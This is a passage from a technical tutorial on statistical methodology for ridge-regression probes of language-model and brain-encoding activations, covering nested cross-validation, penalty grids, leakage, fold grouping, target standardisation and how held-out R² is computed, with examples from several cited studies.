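The cross-validated error at the chosen λ is the lowest of several noisy estimates, so on average it is too low. A penalty can have the lowest error partly because of how the items happened to be divided into folds. For λ alone this bias is usually small, because neighbouring penalties give almost the same predictions and therefore similar errors. A separate test set removes the bias entirely. If there are too few items for one, the researcher can use nested cross-validation. She sets one outer fold aside, runs the whole K-fold selection on the remaining items, refits with the chosen λ and scores the outer fold once. She repeats this for each outer fold. The chosen λ may differ between folds, so the score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of λ, rather than one particular probe.

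*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used this method on a problem with few items and many dimensions. The study tests whether a language model, Gemma3-27B, can tell when a researcher has added a vector to its activations. For each of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, the researchers took the layer-37 activation at the end of a prompt about the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They multiplied this concept vector by four, added it to the model's residual stream, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, running 100 trials per concept. The detection rate, the share of trials in which the model claimed to detect an injection, ranged from 0% to 100% across concepts and averaged 38.2%. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict this rate from the concept vector.

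Each vector has 5,376 entries, more than ten times the number of concepts. The researchers used five outer folds of 100 concepts. For each outer fold, they ran three-fold cross-validation on the other 400 concepts, fitting on about 267 and validating on about 133. They tested 25 values of the penalty λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻² to 10⁸. Each outer fold required 75 fits to choose λ and one more to refit, or 380 fits across all five. The selected penalty was λ ≈ 1.47 × 10⁷ in every outer fold, and the held-out R² was 0.444. For later experiments, the researchers fitted a final probe to all 500 concepts, using the median of the selected penalties.

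A penalty of fifteen million is moderate for vectors this long. Their average length is 4,664, so their average squared length is about 2.2 × 10⁷. When d exceeds n, the average s² over the directions that the items span is roughly the same. If the software sums the squared errors, as scikit-learn does, the probe keeps about 60% of its OLS weight along a direction with average s².

A large λ can also suppress hundreds of weaker directions without losing most of the signal, because the signal lies mostly near the direction of greatest variance. When the researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length, this leading principal direction held 18.4% of the variance, and the penalty shrinks the probe's weight along a direction that strong by less than 1%. The direction is almost parallel to the difference between the average vectors of often-detected and rarely-detected concepts. A concept's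 position along this difference alone predicts its detection rate with an R² of 0.309.

### Grids that are too narrow

Cross-validation can only choose among the penalties it tries. nidl's *RidgeCVCallback* (2025), a tool that fits ridge probes to networks for brain images, tries 0.1, 1 and 10 by default. It chooses among them by five-fold cross-validation and scores the probe on separate test data, so the choice of penalty doesn't inflate the test score. Scikit-learn's ridge routine has the same defaults. These values work well when the activations are standardised and items greatly outnumber dimensions, since the probe then needs little penalty.

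For the concept vectors in the introspection study, even λ = 10 is over a million times too small. All three defaults would leave the probe practically unpenalised, and cross-validation would choose between three almost identical fits. Standardising the features doesn't solve this. In the earlier table, with 4,096 standardised features and 2,000 items, the best λ was 4,096 and gave an R² of 0.11. With λ = 10 the R² would be about −0.2. A researcher whose grid stopped at 10 might wrongly conclude from that score that the layer holds no information about the target.

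If the chosen λ is the smallest or largest value in the grid, the grid may be too narrow. Plotting the cross-validated error against the logarithm of λ makes this easier to see. The curve should fall and then rise, and if it is still falling at the largest value, the grid needs to extend further. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the chosen penalty was near the top of the grid, 23rd of 25 values, but the two larger values, 3.8 × 10⁷ and 10⁸, both did worse. If the grid had stopped at 10⁶, all five outer folds would probably have selected 10⁶, so agreement between folds doesn't show that the grid was wide enough.

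An edge value is sometimes correct. If the activations hold no information about the target, the procedure should choose the largest λ in the grid, and R² should be close to zero. A target without noise may need almost no penalty. Shinkyu cites studies in which the best λ was zero or negative when d exceeded n, which can happen because the many low-variance directions already act as a penalty. In both cases the error curve flattens towards the edge, and extending the grid barely changes the score.

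### Choosing the best layer, token or prompt

Reporting the best test score from 32 layers inflates the score much more than reporting the best from 25 penalties, because probes differ more across layers than across penalties. Suppose the true R² is 0.40 at every layer and the test set has 100 items. The measured R² then has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the errors at the 32 layers were independent, the best score would average about 0.56. The inflation is smaller for real layers, which share most of their errors because they process the same items and neighbouring layers have similar activations. It also shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 test items, the standard deviation is below 0.01, and the best of 32 independent scores would average less than 0.42.

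With 32 layers, five token positions and ten prompt wordings, there are 1,600 combinations to choose from. The remedy is to treat every such choice like λ. In nested cross-validation, the researcher uses the inner folds to choose the combination of layer, position, prompt and penalty, and the outer fold to score only that combination. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which predicts brain activity from language-model features, uses only the training data to select or fit the penalty, the time lags, the number of principal components and the transformations for its control analyses. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the layer in advance, or report the scores of all layers without highlighting the best.

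Many careful studies choose the penalty without using the test data, but choose the layer by its test score. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) used nested cross-validation to fit ridge regressions from language-model activations to brain recordings, but then selected the layer with the best held-out R². This inflates the language model's score, but probably doesn't weaken the paper's argument that simple features account for most of what the language model predicts, since a higher score makes that harder to show.

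The introspection study has a similar gap in a different analysis. The researchers tried several detection-rate cut-offs for dividing the concepts into successes and failures. They fitted a linear classifier to the concept vectors for each cut-off and kept 32%, which gave the best cross-validated separation. They then reported 75.6% balanced accuracy from five-fold cross-validation on the same concepts, without describing any nesting, so that figure is probably slightly too high. The R² of 0.444 is unaffected because the ridge regression predicts the detection rates themselves.

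### Leakage through the features

Information about the test targets can also leak in when a researcher selects activation entries before fitting the probe. Suppose she has 100 items and a target of pure noise, and she keeps only the activation entry, out of 4,096, that correlates best with the target. That correlation will typically be close to 0.4. If she used all 100 items to choose the entry, cross-validating a probe on it afterwards will give an R² above 0.1, even though the activations contain no information about the target. To avoid this, she has to repeat the selection within each training fold. Computing principal components on all the items is a less serious mistake, because the components don't depend on the targets.

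Training the network itself can have the same effect. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, refit the last layer of image networks with a ridge penalty. They point out that the estimates are biased if the rest of the network was trained on the same items, so they train the network on one fold, refit the last layer on another, and then swap the folds.

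The same problem arises if someone fine-tunes a language model to predict the ratings of 1,000 reviews and then fits a ridge probe to its activations for those reviews. The activations will reflect accidental features of those 1,000 ratings. Cross-validating the probe doesn't help, because the fine-tuning included every held-out review. The case is different when researchers probe a pretrained model for the locations of towns in its training text, because they want to find out what the model learned from that text. But a high R² there doesn't show that the model could locate a town that the text never mentioned.

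### Which items must stay together

Cross-validation predicts performance on new items only if the left-out items are new to the probe. Suppose a researcher puts each of 500 towns into ten differently worded prompts and divides the 5,000 activations at random into five folds. Each left-out prompt then has about seven others about the same town in the training data. If the wording barely changes the activation, a probe with 4,096 weights can score well by memorising 500 latitudes, even if she has shuffled the latitudes among the towns. Memorising no longer helps if she keeps all ten prompts for a town in the same fold.

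The same applies to tokens from one document and to patches or pixels from one image. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) tested how well the activations of a network that estimates surface orientation in photographs predict the network's own error at each pixel. They fitted the probe on 83,712 pixels from 327 images and tested it on the same number of pixels from 327 other images. Pixels from the same wall have similar activations and errors, so a random split of pixels would have let the fit exploit that similarity. The similarity also means that the test set contains far less information than 83,712 independent pixels would.

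With recordings over time, the neighbours are adjacent moments. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), which predicts electrical activity in the brain from the activations of a speech-recognition network, holds out continuous stretches of audio to keep the regression from interpolating between nearly identical samples on either side of a left-out one. *LITcoder* measured the effect on two datasets of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Scores were substantially higher with shuffled folds than with contiguous blocks, and discarding the samples at the borders between blocks lowered the scores further.

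Feghhi and colleagues show how badly shuffling can mislead. They reanalysed data that an influential earlier study had used to rank 43 models by how well they predict brain activity. The language model GPT2-XL had ranked first. In the main dataset, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which took one scan after each sentence. One experiment had 96 passages of four sentences, and the other had 72 passages of three or four. The earlier study had assigned sentences to folds at random, so the training data usually included other sentences from the same passage as a test sentence.

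When Feghhi and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the same way, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain activity best and its middle layers worst. When they kept whole passages together, the middle layers did best. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Shuffling therefore raised the scores and also nearly reversed the ranking of the layers.

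They then built a set of features with no linguistic content. They gave each sentence its own column, then blurred the features within each passage so that neighbouring sentences were similar but different passages remained unrelated. With shuffled folds, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second. When whole passages are left out, such features cannot help predict brain activity for those passages, because their columns are zero throughout the training data and ridge regression gives them no weight.

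Random folds are especially misleading for brain recordings because the noise also persists from one scan to the next. Probes for latitude or year don't have this problem, since their targets are exact. But random folds will still overstate R² if items with similar activations share a target value for reasons that don't extend to new items.

The inner folds have to be grouped as well. If the outer folds keep documents together but the inner folds split tokens at random, the selected λ tends to be too small, because a probe that memorises documents also scores well on the inner validation tokens. The outer score is still a valid estimate, but it is lower than it could be. Leave-one-out and GCV have the same weakness, since both measure the error on one item while its neighbours remain in the training data. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* addresses this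 problem for GCV.

That 2024 paper gives a corrected formula, CorrGCV, but to use it the researcher must know how strongly the samples correlate. A simpler option is to leave out whole groups, and the leave-one-out shortcut extends to this case. For a group g, the left-out residuals are (I − H_g)⁻¹ times the ordinary residuals, where H_g is the block of H for that group.

The appropriate group depends on the data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with four sets of brain recordings, keeps passages together in one dataset, stories in another, and sentences in a third, whose items are single words. It splits the sentences in the fourth at random, which is reasonable if they are unrelated. Larger groups make the test stricter but leave fewer independent units. The story dataset contains 1,317 time points but only eight stories, so its score depends heavily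 on how typical those eight are.

Slow trends can recur from one block to the next, so leaving out whole blocks does not rule out every effect of time. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* therefore compared real language-model features with control features, including the same features shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The real features beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the baseline and the best control. The time-shifted features were among the controls that most often did best.

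The grouping also determines which new items the score applies to. Most of the 500 concepts in the introspection study come from 20 categories, such as animals, professions and emotions, and average detection rates differ between categories. The study describes no grouping by category, so its R² of 0.444 applies to new concepts from categories already in the training data. Detection rates could be harder to predict for a new category. Testing that would require leaving out whole categories, just as a test of a latitude probe can leave out whole countries.

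## What standardising the target does and does not change

In the town example, the researcher standardised latitude as well as the activations. Standardising the activations changes how the penalty acts on the weights, but standardising the target usually changes only the units. A ridge probe with one target and a fitted constant gets the same held-out R² whether latitude is in degrees, radians or standard deviations.

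### Why R² stays the same

Take any number m and any positive number s, and replace each target value y by y′ = (y − m)/s. Z-scoring is the case in which m is the mean and s the standard deviation. For the new target, the probe looks for weights w′ and a constant b′ that minimise

‖y′ − Xw′ − b′‖² + λ‖w′‖².

Now write w′ = w/s and b′ = (b − m)/s. The m cancels, each residual becomes the old residual divided by s, and the whole expression becomes

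(1/s²) × (‖y − Xw − b‖² + λ‖w‖²).

Standardising the target subtracts its mean m and divides by its standard deviation s. If we write the new probe's weights as w/s and its intercept as (b − m)/s, its ridge objective is the original one divided by s², so the same w and b minimise both. The new probe's weights are therefore the old ones divided by s, and its prediction for any item is (ŷ − m)/s, where ŷ is the old prediction. Every error is divided by s, including errors on held-out items. The squared errors of the probe and of guessing the mean are both divided by s², so R² stays the same. Cross-validation also selects the same λ, because the squared error at every candidate λ is divided by s².

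In the town example, fitting latitude in degrees with λ = 1 gives weights of 7.1 and 2.7 instead of 0.71 and 0.27. The prediction for town D is 49.8 degrees either way.

This is why one grid of penalties can work for targets in unrelated units. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk standardised the activations within each fold and fitted an unpenalised constant, but do not mention scaling the target. Their targets were the errors of three networks: angles for a network that estimates surface orientation, negative log-likelihoods for an image classifier, and squared pixel differences for a network that fills in missing parts of images. They searched the same ten penalties, from 10⁻⁶ to 1,000, for all three.

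The proof works because dividing the target and the weights by s divides both the squared error and the ridge penalty by s². The lasso penalty is divided only by s, so a lasso with penalty λ on the z-scored target matches one with penalty λs on the original. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used lasso probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries. If latitude has a standard deviation of 25 degrees, z-scoring it without changing λ makes the lasso penalty 25 times as strong.

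### Leakage through target scaling

The proof does not require m and s to come from the training data. If a researcher z-scores death years over the whole dataset before splitting it, m and s depend on the test targets, but R² is exactly the same as it would be without z-scoring.

This holds only if every item gets the same m and s. Suppose she standardises the training latitudes with the training mean and the test latitudes with the test mean. If a probe places every test town 10 degrees too far south, that error can then disappear entirely, because the separate centring removes differences in average latitude between the two sets.

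If the ridge fit has no constant, centring the target is essential, though dividing it by its standard deviation still makes no difference. When the activations are centred and the target is not, the weights stay the same but every prediction is too low by the target's mean. For death years with a mean of 1600 and a standard deviation of 300, this lowers R² by (1600/300)², or about 28. Gallant Lab's ridge software requires zero-mean activations and targets when the user turns the constant off.

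If the probe has no constant term, standardising the target with whole-dataset statistics leaks a little information about the test items. The predictions centre on the mean of all the items, which is closer to the test mean than the training mean is. For a pure-noise target with 80 training and 20 test items, this raises R² by about 0.02 on average. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the gain is about 0.0002. Computing m and s from the training items alone avoids the leak and takes no extra work.

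### Converting errors back into years or degrees

If the target has mean 0 and variance 1 over the items being scored, guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of 1, so

mean squared error = 1 − R².

When the target is standardised with training-set statistics, the test mean squared error only approximately equals 1 − R², because the test items have a slightly different mean and variance from the training items. In the town example, the four test latitudes have a variance of 0.98 in standardised units, so the mean squared error is 0.133 and 1 − R² is 0.135.

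Multiplying the root mean squared error by s, the standard deviation used to z-score the target, converts it back to the original units. The converted error equals the target's standard deviation times √(1 − R²). With a standard deviation of 300 years, an R² of 0.78 means a root mean squared error of 141 years, and an R² of 0.99 still means one of 30 years.

Two targets can therefore have the same R² but different errors in their original units. When Barenholtz split places at random, the Llama-2-7B probes had an R² of 0.89 for both latitude and longitude, but the median error was 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude. Longitude varies more, so the same share of unexplained variance corresponds to a larger error in degrees.

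### Several targets with one penalty

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew maps by projecting activations for held-out places onto learned latitude and longitude directions. Such a map needs two targets, which software usually accepts in one call. Eickenberg (2018) explains in *How does multiple target Ridge Regression work in scikit learn?* that ridge regression always treats the targets separately, but a standard grid search needs a single score and so picks one λ for all of them.

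If that score is the squared error averaged over targets, the target with the largest variance dominates it. In the invented example below, latitude has a standard deviation of 25 degrees and longitude 75, so longitude has nine times the variance.

| λ | Latitude, 1 − R² | Longitude, 1 − R² | Average error in squared degrees | Average error after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1,219 | 0.35 |
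| 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 1,025 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 931 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1,153 | 0.41 |

Latitude does best with λ = 100 and longitude with λ = 1,000. If they share one penalty and are measured in degrees, the average error is lowest at λ = 1,000, and latitude's R² drops from 0.78 to 0.72. After z-scoring, both targets count equally and the average error is lowest at λ = 100, so longitude's R² drops by 0.04 instead. Both targets reach their best R² only with separate penalties, and z-scoring then makes no difference again.

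Scikit-learn's `RidgeCV` can choose a separate penalty for each target, but it doesn't by default. Barenholtz fitted latitude and longitude jointly when testing on held-out continents. With the default setting and targets in degrees, longitude would have had more influence on the shared penalty λ.

The best penalty can differ widely between targets. In a worked example in Gallant Lab's *Kernel ridge with cross-validation*, a shared search over four targets returns λ = 100, while separate searches return 1, 0.01, 100 and 100. The second target therefore gets a penalty 10,000 times larger than it would alone. Z-scoring changes how much each target influences the choice of λ, but it can't fix this mismatch because all the targets still share one λ.

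Brain-encoding studies fit thousands of targets at once, one for each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue). *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) standardises activations and brain responses within each training fold and reports a single penalty of 0.2. If the grid search that chose this penalty used squared error, standardising the responses kept high-variance voxels from dominating the choice.

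*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, the 2026 vision study that standardises with fitting-set statistics, instead uses a separate λ for each voxel, between 10² and 10⁸. It fits no intercept, so centring the responses takes the place of one. Dividing the responses by their standard deviations does not affect the scores, because each voxel has its own penalty and the study reports correlations, which do not depend on units.

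Averaging can also distort the final score. Suppose R² is 0.50 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, with the same standard deviations as in the table. Pooling the squared errors in degrees gives a combined R² of 0.86, while z-scoring the targets first gives 0.70, the plain average of the two. Reporting both values avoids the ambiguity.

### Gradient descent and weight sizes

Some researchers train probes by gradient descent instead of solving the ridge formula. With plain gradient descent from zero, dividing the target by s divides the weights by s at every step, so early stopping has the same effect in either unit. The target's mean matters more, because the constant term has to move from zero to the mean. Adam, a popular variant, moves each parameter by roughly a fixed amount per step, however large the error. If the targets are death years with a mean of 1600, the constant needs about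 1.6 million steps of 0.001 to reach it. A probe stopped after 10,000 steps would have a very negative R² even if the activations contained the year exactly. Z-scoring prevents this by setting the target's mean to 0.

Standardising the target also makes the sizes of weight vectors easier to compare. A probe for years with a standard deviation of 300 has weights 300 times as large as the same probe for z-scored years, so comparing their size with that of weights for latitude in degrees isn't very informative. After z-scoring, both sets of weights are in standard deviations of the target. Their sizes can still differ because one target is noisier or its probe has a larger λ. The angle between the two weight vectors doesn't depend on the targets' units.

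### Z-scoring within groups

Researchers sometimes z-score the target separately within each country, recording session or rater. Each group then has its own m and s, so the proof no longer applies. Scaling this way also removes all differences between group averages, which may be most of what the probe was predicting.

In Barenholtz's data, 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so predicting the average latitude of its country for every place gives an R² of 0.96. If the target is z-scored within countries, country averages explain none of the variance, and the probe has to predict whether a town lies in the north or south of its own country. Llama-2's predictions correlate with latitude at only 0.35 within countries, so they could explain at most 12% of the within-country variance. A probe fitted to the z-scored target might do better. After Barenholtz removed country information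 from the activations and refitted the probe, the within-country correlation rose to 0.55.

Whether z-scoring within groups improves the target depends on where the group differences come from. The 2026 vision study z-scores each voxel's responses within each scanning session, which makes sense if the level and spread of the signal shift between sessions for reasons unrelated to the images. The choice is harder for ratings. Suppose one person rates three films 2, 3 and 4, and another rates three films 6, 7 and 8. Within-rater z-scoring turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This removes a difference in leniency if they saw the same films, but a real difference in quality if the second person saw better ones. Telling these cases apart from the ratings requires some films that both people rated.

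Z-scoring within small groups can also leak information between the training and test sets. Z-scored values in a group sum to zero, so in a group of two, one item gets +1 and the other −1, and knowing one value determines the other. A ridge probe tends to give similar predictions for similar activations, so if the activations encode the group, the probe will tend to predict the wrong sign for a held-out item whose partner is in the training set. This leakage can lower R² instead of raising it. For a new group, the probe's predictions also can't be converted into degrees or stars without a group mean from another source.

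### Skewed and bounded targets

Z-scoring shifts and rescales a distribution but does not change its shape. Liétard and colleagues also probed for population, which is typically very skewed. Take five cities with 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 10 million people. After z-scoring, the four smaller ones lie between −0.54 and −0.41 and the largest is at 2.00. The largest city accounts for 80% of the variance, so a probe could get a high R² just by recognising it. Taking logarithms before z-scoring gives −1.26, −0.57, −0.27, 0.41 and 1.69.

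Taking the logarithm of population makes errors count as ratios, so predicting 20,000 when the true value is 10,000 is as bad as predicting 10 million when it is 5 million. R² on the log scale can't be compared with R² for the raw population.

Death years are skewed in the other direction. When Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five groups of equal size by year of death, the earliest group covered more than 2,000 years, from 935 BC to 1150, while each of the others covered between 206 and 234 years. The ancient figures therefore have a large influence on R². A rank correlation would reduce that influence because it ignores the distances between years.

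Z-scoring a bounded rating moves its limits but does not stop a linear probe from predicting values beyond them. If ratings from 1 to 5 have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the upper limit becomes 0.89. Clipping predictions to the permitted range never increases the squared error, since the true ratings all lie within that range. For a proportion, such as the detection rates in the introspection study, the researcher can instead predict the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are unbounded. The log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so she first has to move those values slightly inward, and the size of that adjustment affects how much the extreme items influence the fit.

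### Longitude and the globe

Longitude is circular, but a regression treats it as a line from −180 to 180. Fiji is at about 178 and Samoa at about −172, so they are 10 degrees apart on the globe but 350 apart as targets. A probe that can't tell them apart will predict their average, 3 degrees, a meridian that runs through France and Algeria. Z-scoring shifts and rescales the targets but leaves the break between −180 and 180 in the same place on the globe.

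The cut in longitude can affect the scoring too. When Barenholtz left Oceania out of the training data, the median longitude error for Pythia-2.8B was 181 degrees. Two places can't be more than 180 degrees apart in longitude, so the errors must have been measured along a straight line rather than around the globe. Predicting an unseen continent is hard in any case, but some of the measured error comes from the cut. Liétard and colleagues avoided this problem in the score by measuring distance in kilometres, but their probes were still fitted to longitudes that place Fiji and Samoa far apart.

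Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether a text-embedding model represents longitude as a loop. They took a few pairs of places from opposite ends of a range, summed the differences between their vectors to get an axis, and ranked the other places along it, without using regression. They divided the world into three arcs and compared the rankings with the true order using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo to Manhattan across the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180.

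Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. The evidence is limited because each arc had its own axis, and good order along three separate lines doesn't show that the lines join into a loop. The Pacific arc also has few cities in the middle, so just separating Asia and Oceania from North America would give a fairly high correlation.

A better target is the position on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of the longitude. For places on a sphere, this becomes three coordinates:

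x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)
y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)
z = sin(latitude)

Fiji and Samoa now have similar targets. The coordinates also correct for lines of longitude getting closer together towards the poles. Ten degrees of longitude spans about 1,110 km at the equator but about 560 km at 60 degrees north.

*There is a globe in your LLM*, a blog post, fits linear probes to these coordinates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. The author took the activation at the last token of each name, 70% of the way through the model. On a held-out fifth of the places, the straight-line distance through the Earth between true and predicted positions averaged 535 miles (861 km). This somewhat understates the error across all 40,000 places, because the author had first removed about 7,000 whose country the model couldn't name correctly.

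The straight-line distance includes errors in height. The three predicted coordinates need not give a point on the sphere, and the ridge penalty pulls them towards the average location, which is inside the Earth. Dividing the predicted vector by its length puts it on the surface. The network that Chandrasekhar and Melnyk studied does the same with its three outputs to get a surface direction.

Z-scoring can be a mistake when the targets are the x, y and z coordinates of a point. The squared errors in the three coordinates add up to the squared distance between the true and predicted points, so a shared λ chosen on the raw coordinates minimises that squared distance. Z-scoring each coordinate would give extra weight to errors in whichever varies least.

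The post shows that a linear probe can read a globe from the activations, but this doesn't mean that a globe describes them better than a flat map. If the activations represent each country with a separate direction, a weighted sum can assign every country any latitude, longitude or x-coordinate. Countries account for nearly all the variation in location, so in that case probes for the globe and the flat map would both score well.

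## What the held-out R² measures

Two researchers can fit the same probe to the same activations and report different R² values, because software packages and papers compute R² in different ways. Even with one formula, the same prediction error can give a high R² on one set of items and a low R² on another.

### The formula and its reference

For held-out items with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

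R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − m)²,

where m is the constant guess that the probe has to beat. Scikit-learn's *r2_score* sets m to the mean of the items it scores. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, use the training mean instead. They define R² as a comparison between two predictors, and a predictor cannot know the mean of items it has not seen.

No constant has a smaller squared error on the test items than their own mean, so scikit-learn's version is never the higher of the two. The two versions hardly differ with a random split of thousands of items, and in the town example both means are 40. They can differ greatly when whole groups are held out. Suppose a probe is trained on every continent except Oceania, the training latitudes average 30 degrees, and the held-out places have a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 15. If the probe predicts −20 for every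 held-out place, its R² is 0 against the test mean and 0.92 against the training mean. The 0.92 comes entirely from predicting the continent's average latitude correctly, since the predictions don't distinguish between places within it.

R² has no lower limit. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, the squared errors sum to 8. Guessing the mean every time would give a sum of 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. Overfitting or a constant offset in the predictions can make R² negative.

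### Guessing the mean under leave-one-out

Predicting the training mean ought to score 0. Under leave-one-out it scores less if m is the mean of all n items, because removing an item pushes the mean of the others away from it. The mean without item i is (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1), so the error on that item is

yᵢ − (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1) = (n/(n − 1)) × (yᵢ − ȳ).

Every error is n/(n − 1) times the item's distance from the overall mean, which gives

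R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))².

Predicting each item with the mean of the other n − 1 items gives an R² of 1 − (n/(n − 1))², which is −0.11 for 20 items and −0.004 for 500. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) proves this formula and corrects for it by comparing each prediction with that mean. For the eight fitting towns with λ = 100, the average squared left-out error was 1.22, which is lower than the error of (8/7)², or 1.31, from guessing the mean of the other seven. The correction therefore raises R² from −0.22 to 0.07. With λ = 1, it raises R² from 0.35 to 0.50.

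Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that the training mean and the left-out value have a correlation of exactly −1. On random data, their penalised regressions had a median R² of −0.016. They also warn that leave-one-out favours weak penalties, since a strongly penalised model stays close to the training mean. Their main evidence comes from classifiers scored by how well the pooled predictions ranked the cases. The warning also applies to choosing λ by the correlation between left-out predictions and targets, but not to choosing it by squared error. The choice of m affects every λ alike, and the squared error is unbiased for a probe trained on n − 1 items.

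Predicting the training mean gives a much lower R² when the folds are groups with different target averages. With five equal folds and 80% of the target's variance between them, this prediction scores −0.45 when R² is computed against the overall mean. A score of −0.2 on held-out regions may therefore still be better than predicting the training mean.

### R² and the squared correlation

Many brain-encoding studies report the correlation r between predictions and targets. Its square equals R² only when the predictions have the right mean and spread, though people often treat the two as the same.

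Take a target with variance 1 whose best linear predictor explains a share ρ² of it. That predictor has variance ρ², and its covariance with the target is also ρ². If the penalty multiplies the predictions by c, the mean squared error is 1 − 2cρ² + c²ρ², so

R² = ρ²(2c − c²).

Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the size of a correlation, so r² stays at ρ². The table shows what happens to a predictor with ρ² = 0.64.

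| Change to the predictions | R² | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| halved (c = 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| doubled (c = 2) | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| shifted by half a standard deviation of the target | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| sign reversed (c = −1) | −1.92 | 0.64 |

In general, with the test mean as reference,

R² = r² − (r − s)² − b²,

where s is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the targets, and b is the difference between their means in standard deviations of the target. The squared correlation is therefore the R² that the probe would get if the researcher could refit its scale and offset on the test items. For the four test towns, r² is 0.99 and R² is 0.86. The predictions lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the true latitudes, but they are spread only two-thirds as widely.

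Whether R² or the correlation is the better measure depends on the claim. The correlation suits the question of whether the activations contain information about latitude, because it ignores errors of scale, which matter little there. But it also hides errors that would be obvious to anyone using the predictions. *Correlation Is Not Prediction*, a review of brain-scan evidence in multiple sclerosis guidelines, objects that a correlation gives no evidence of calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual values. Reporting both measures is easy, and a large gap between them usually means that λ is too strong or that the test items differ systematically from the training items.

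### The spread of the sample

R² measures error relative to the target's standard deviation, so an error of 10 units gives an R² of 0.75 when the standard deviation is 20 and 0.31 when it is 12. A latitude probe will therefore tend to score higher on towns from the whole world than on towns from Europe, even if its error in degrees is the same.

A small share of the items can change the spread considerably. Suppose a probe has an error of 10 on targets with a standard deviation of 12, which gives an R² of 0.31. If we replace a tenth of the items with equally varied ones whose mean is 60 units away, and the probe predicts these with the same error, R² rises to 0.79. The probe may only be sorting items into two groups.

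*Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia* predicts patients' language scores from brain damage. It reports the root mean squared error as well as R², because R² is low when the true scores fall in a narrow range, even if the predictions are close.

This makes fixed thresholds hard to justify. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) trained a network to compress the air pressure along a wing section into two numbers and reconstruct it. They used ridge regression to read physical quantities from those two numbers, and adopted an earlier suggestion that an R² above 0.85 is sufficient. One quantity was the angle between the wing and the airflow, which ran from 0 to 10 degrees in steps of one. Over that range, an R² of 0.85 corresponds to an error of 1.2 degrees. If the angles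 had run from 0 to 5 degrees, the same error would have given an R² of 0.49. Their scores were practically 1, so the choice of threshold made no difference in that case.

On one fixed test set, R² and squared error always rank layers or models the same way. Across datasets, we can't tell from a difference in R² alone which network holds more precise information. It is safer to compare errors in the target's original units, or to resample the items so that the target has the same distribution in each dataset.

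### Averaging over folds and targets

After cross-validation, a researcher can add up the squared errors from all folds and compute one R², or compute an R² for each fold and average them. According to scikit-learn's *cross_val_predict* page, the two results can differ. Hawinkel and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with 20 to 100 items, one predictor and ten folds. Pooling the errors gave an unbiased R² with low variance. Averaging the R² values from each fold, each computed with that fold's own variance, gave an unstable R² that was far too low in small samples and still somewhat biased at 100 items.

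The bias arises because the targets in a small fold are sometimes close together, and dividing by their tiny variance produces a very negative score. Suppose a probe always predicts the true population mean, so its R² should be 0. In folds of g normally distributed targets, its R² averages −1/(g − 3), which is −0.50 for folds of 5, −0.14 for folds of 10 and −0.01 for folds of 100. If all the targets in a fold are identical, scikit-learn by default returns 0 for any imperfect prediction, however large the error.

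A contributor to the scikit-learn mailing list, in *Why is cross_val_predict discouraged?*, argues for averaging within folds first, partly because a correlation over pooled predictions picks up differences between folds. This is a good argument against pooling correlations but a weaker one against pooling squared errors, since the mean squared error is the same either way when the folds are of equal size. When the folds are countries or continents, though, pooled R² partly reflects how accurately the probe places a whole country, while R² computed within each fold measures only how well the probe separates places inside it.

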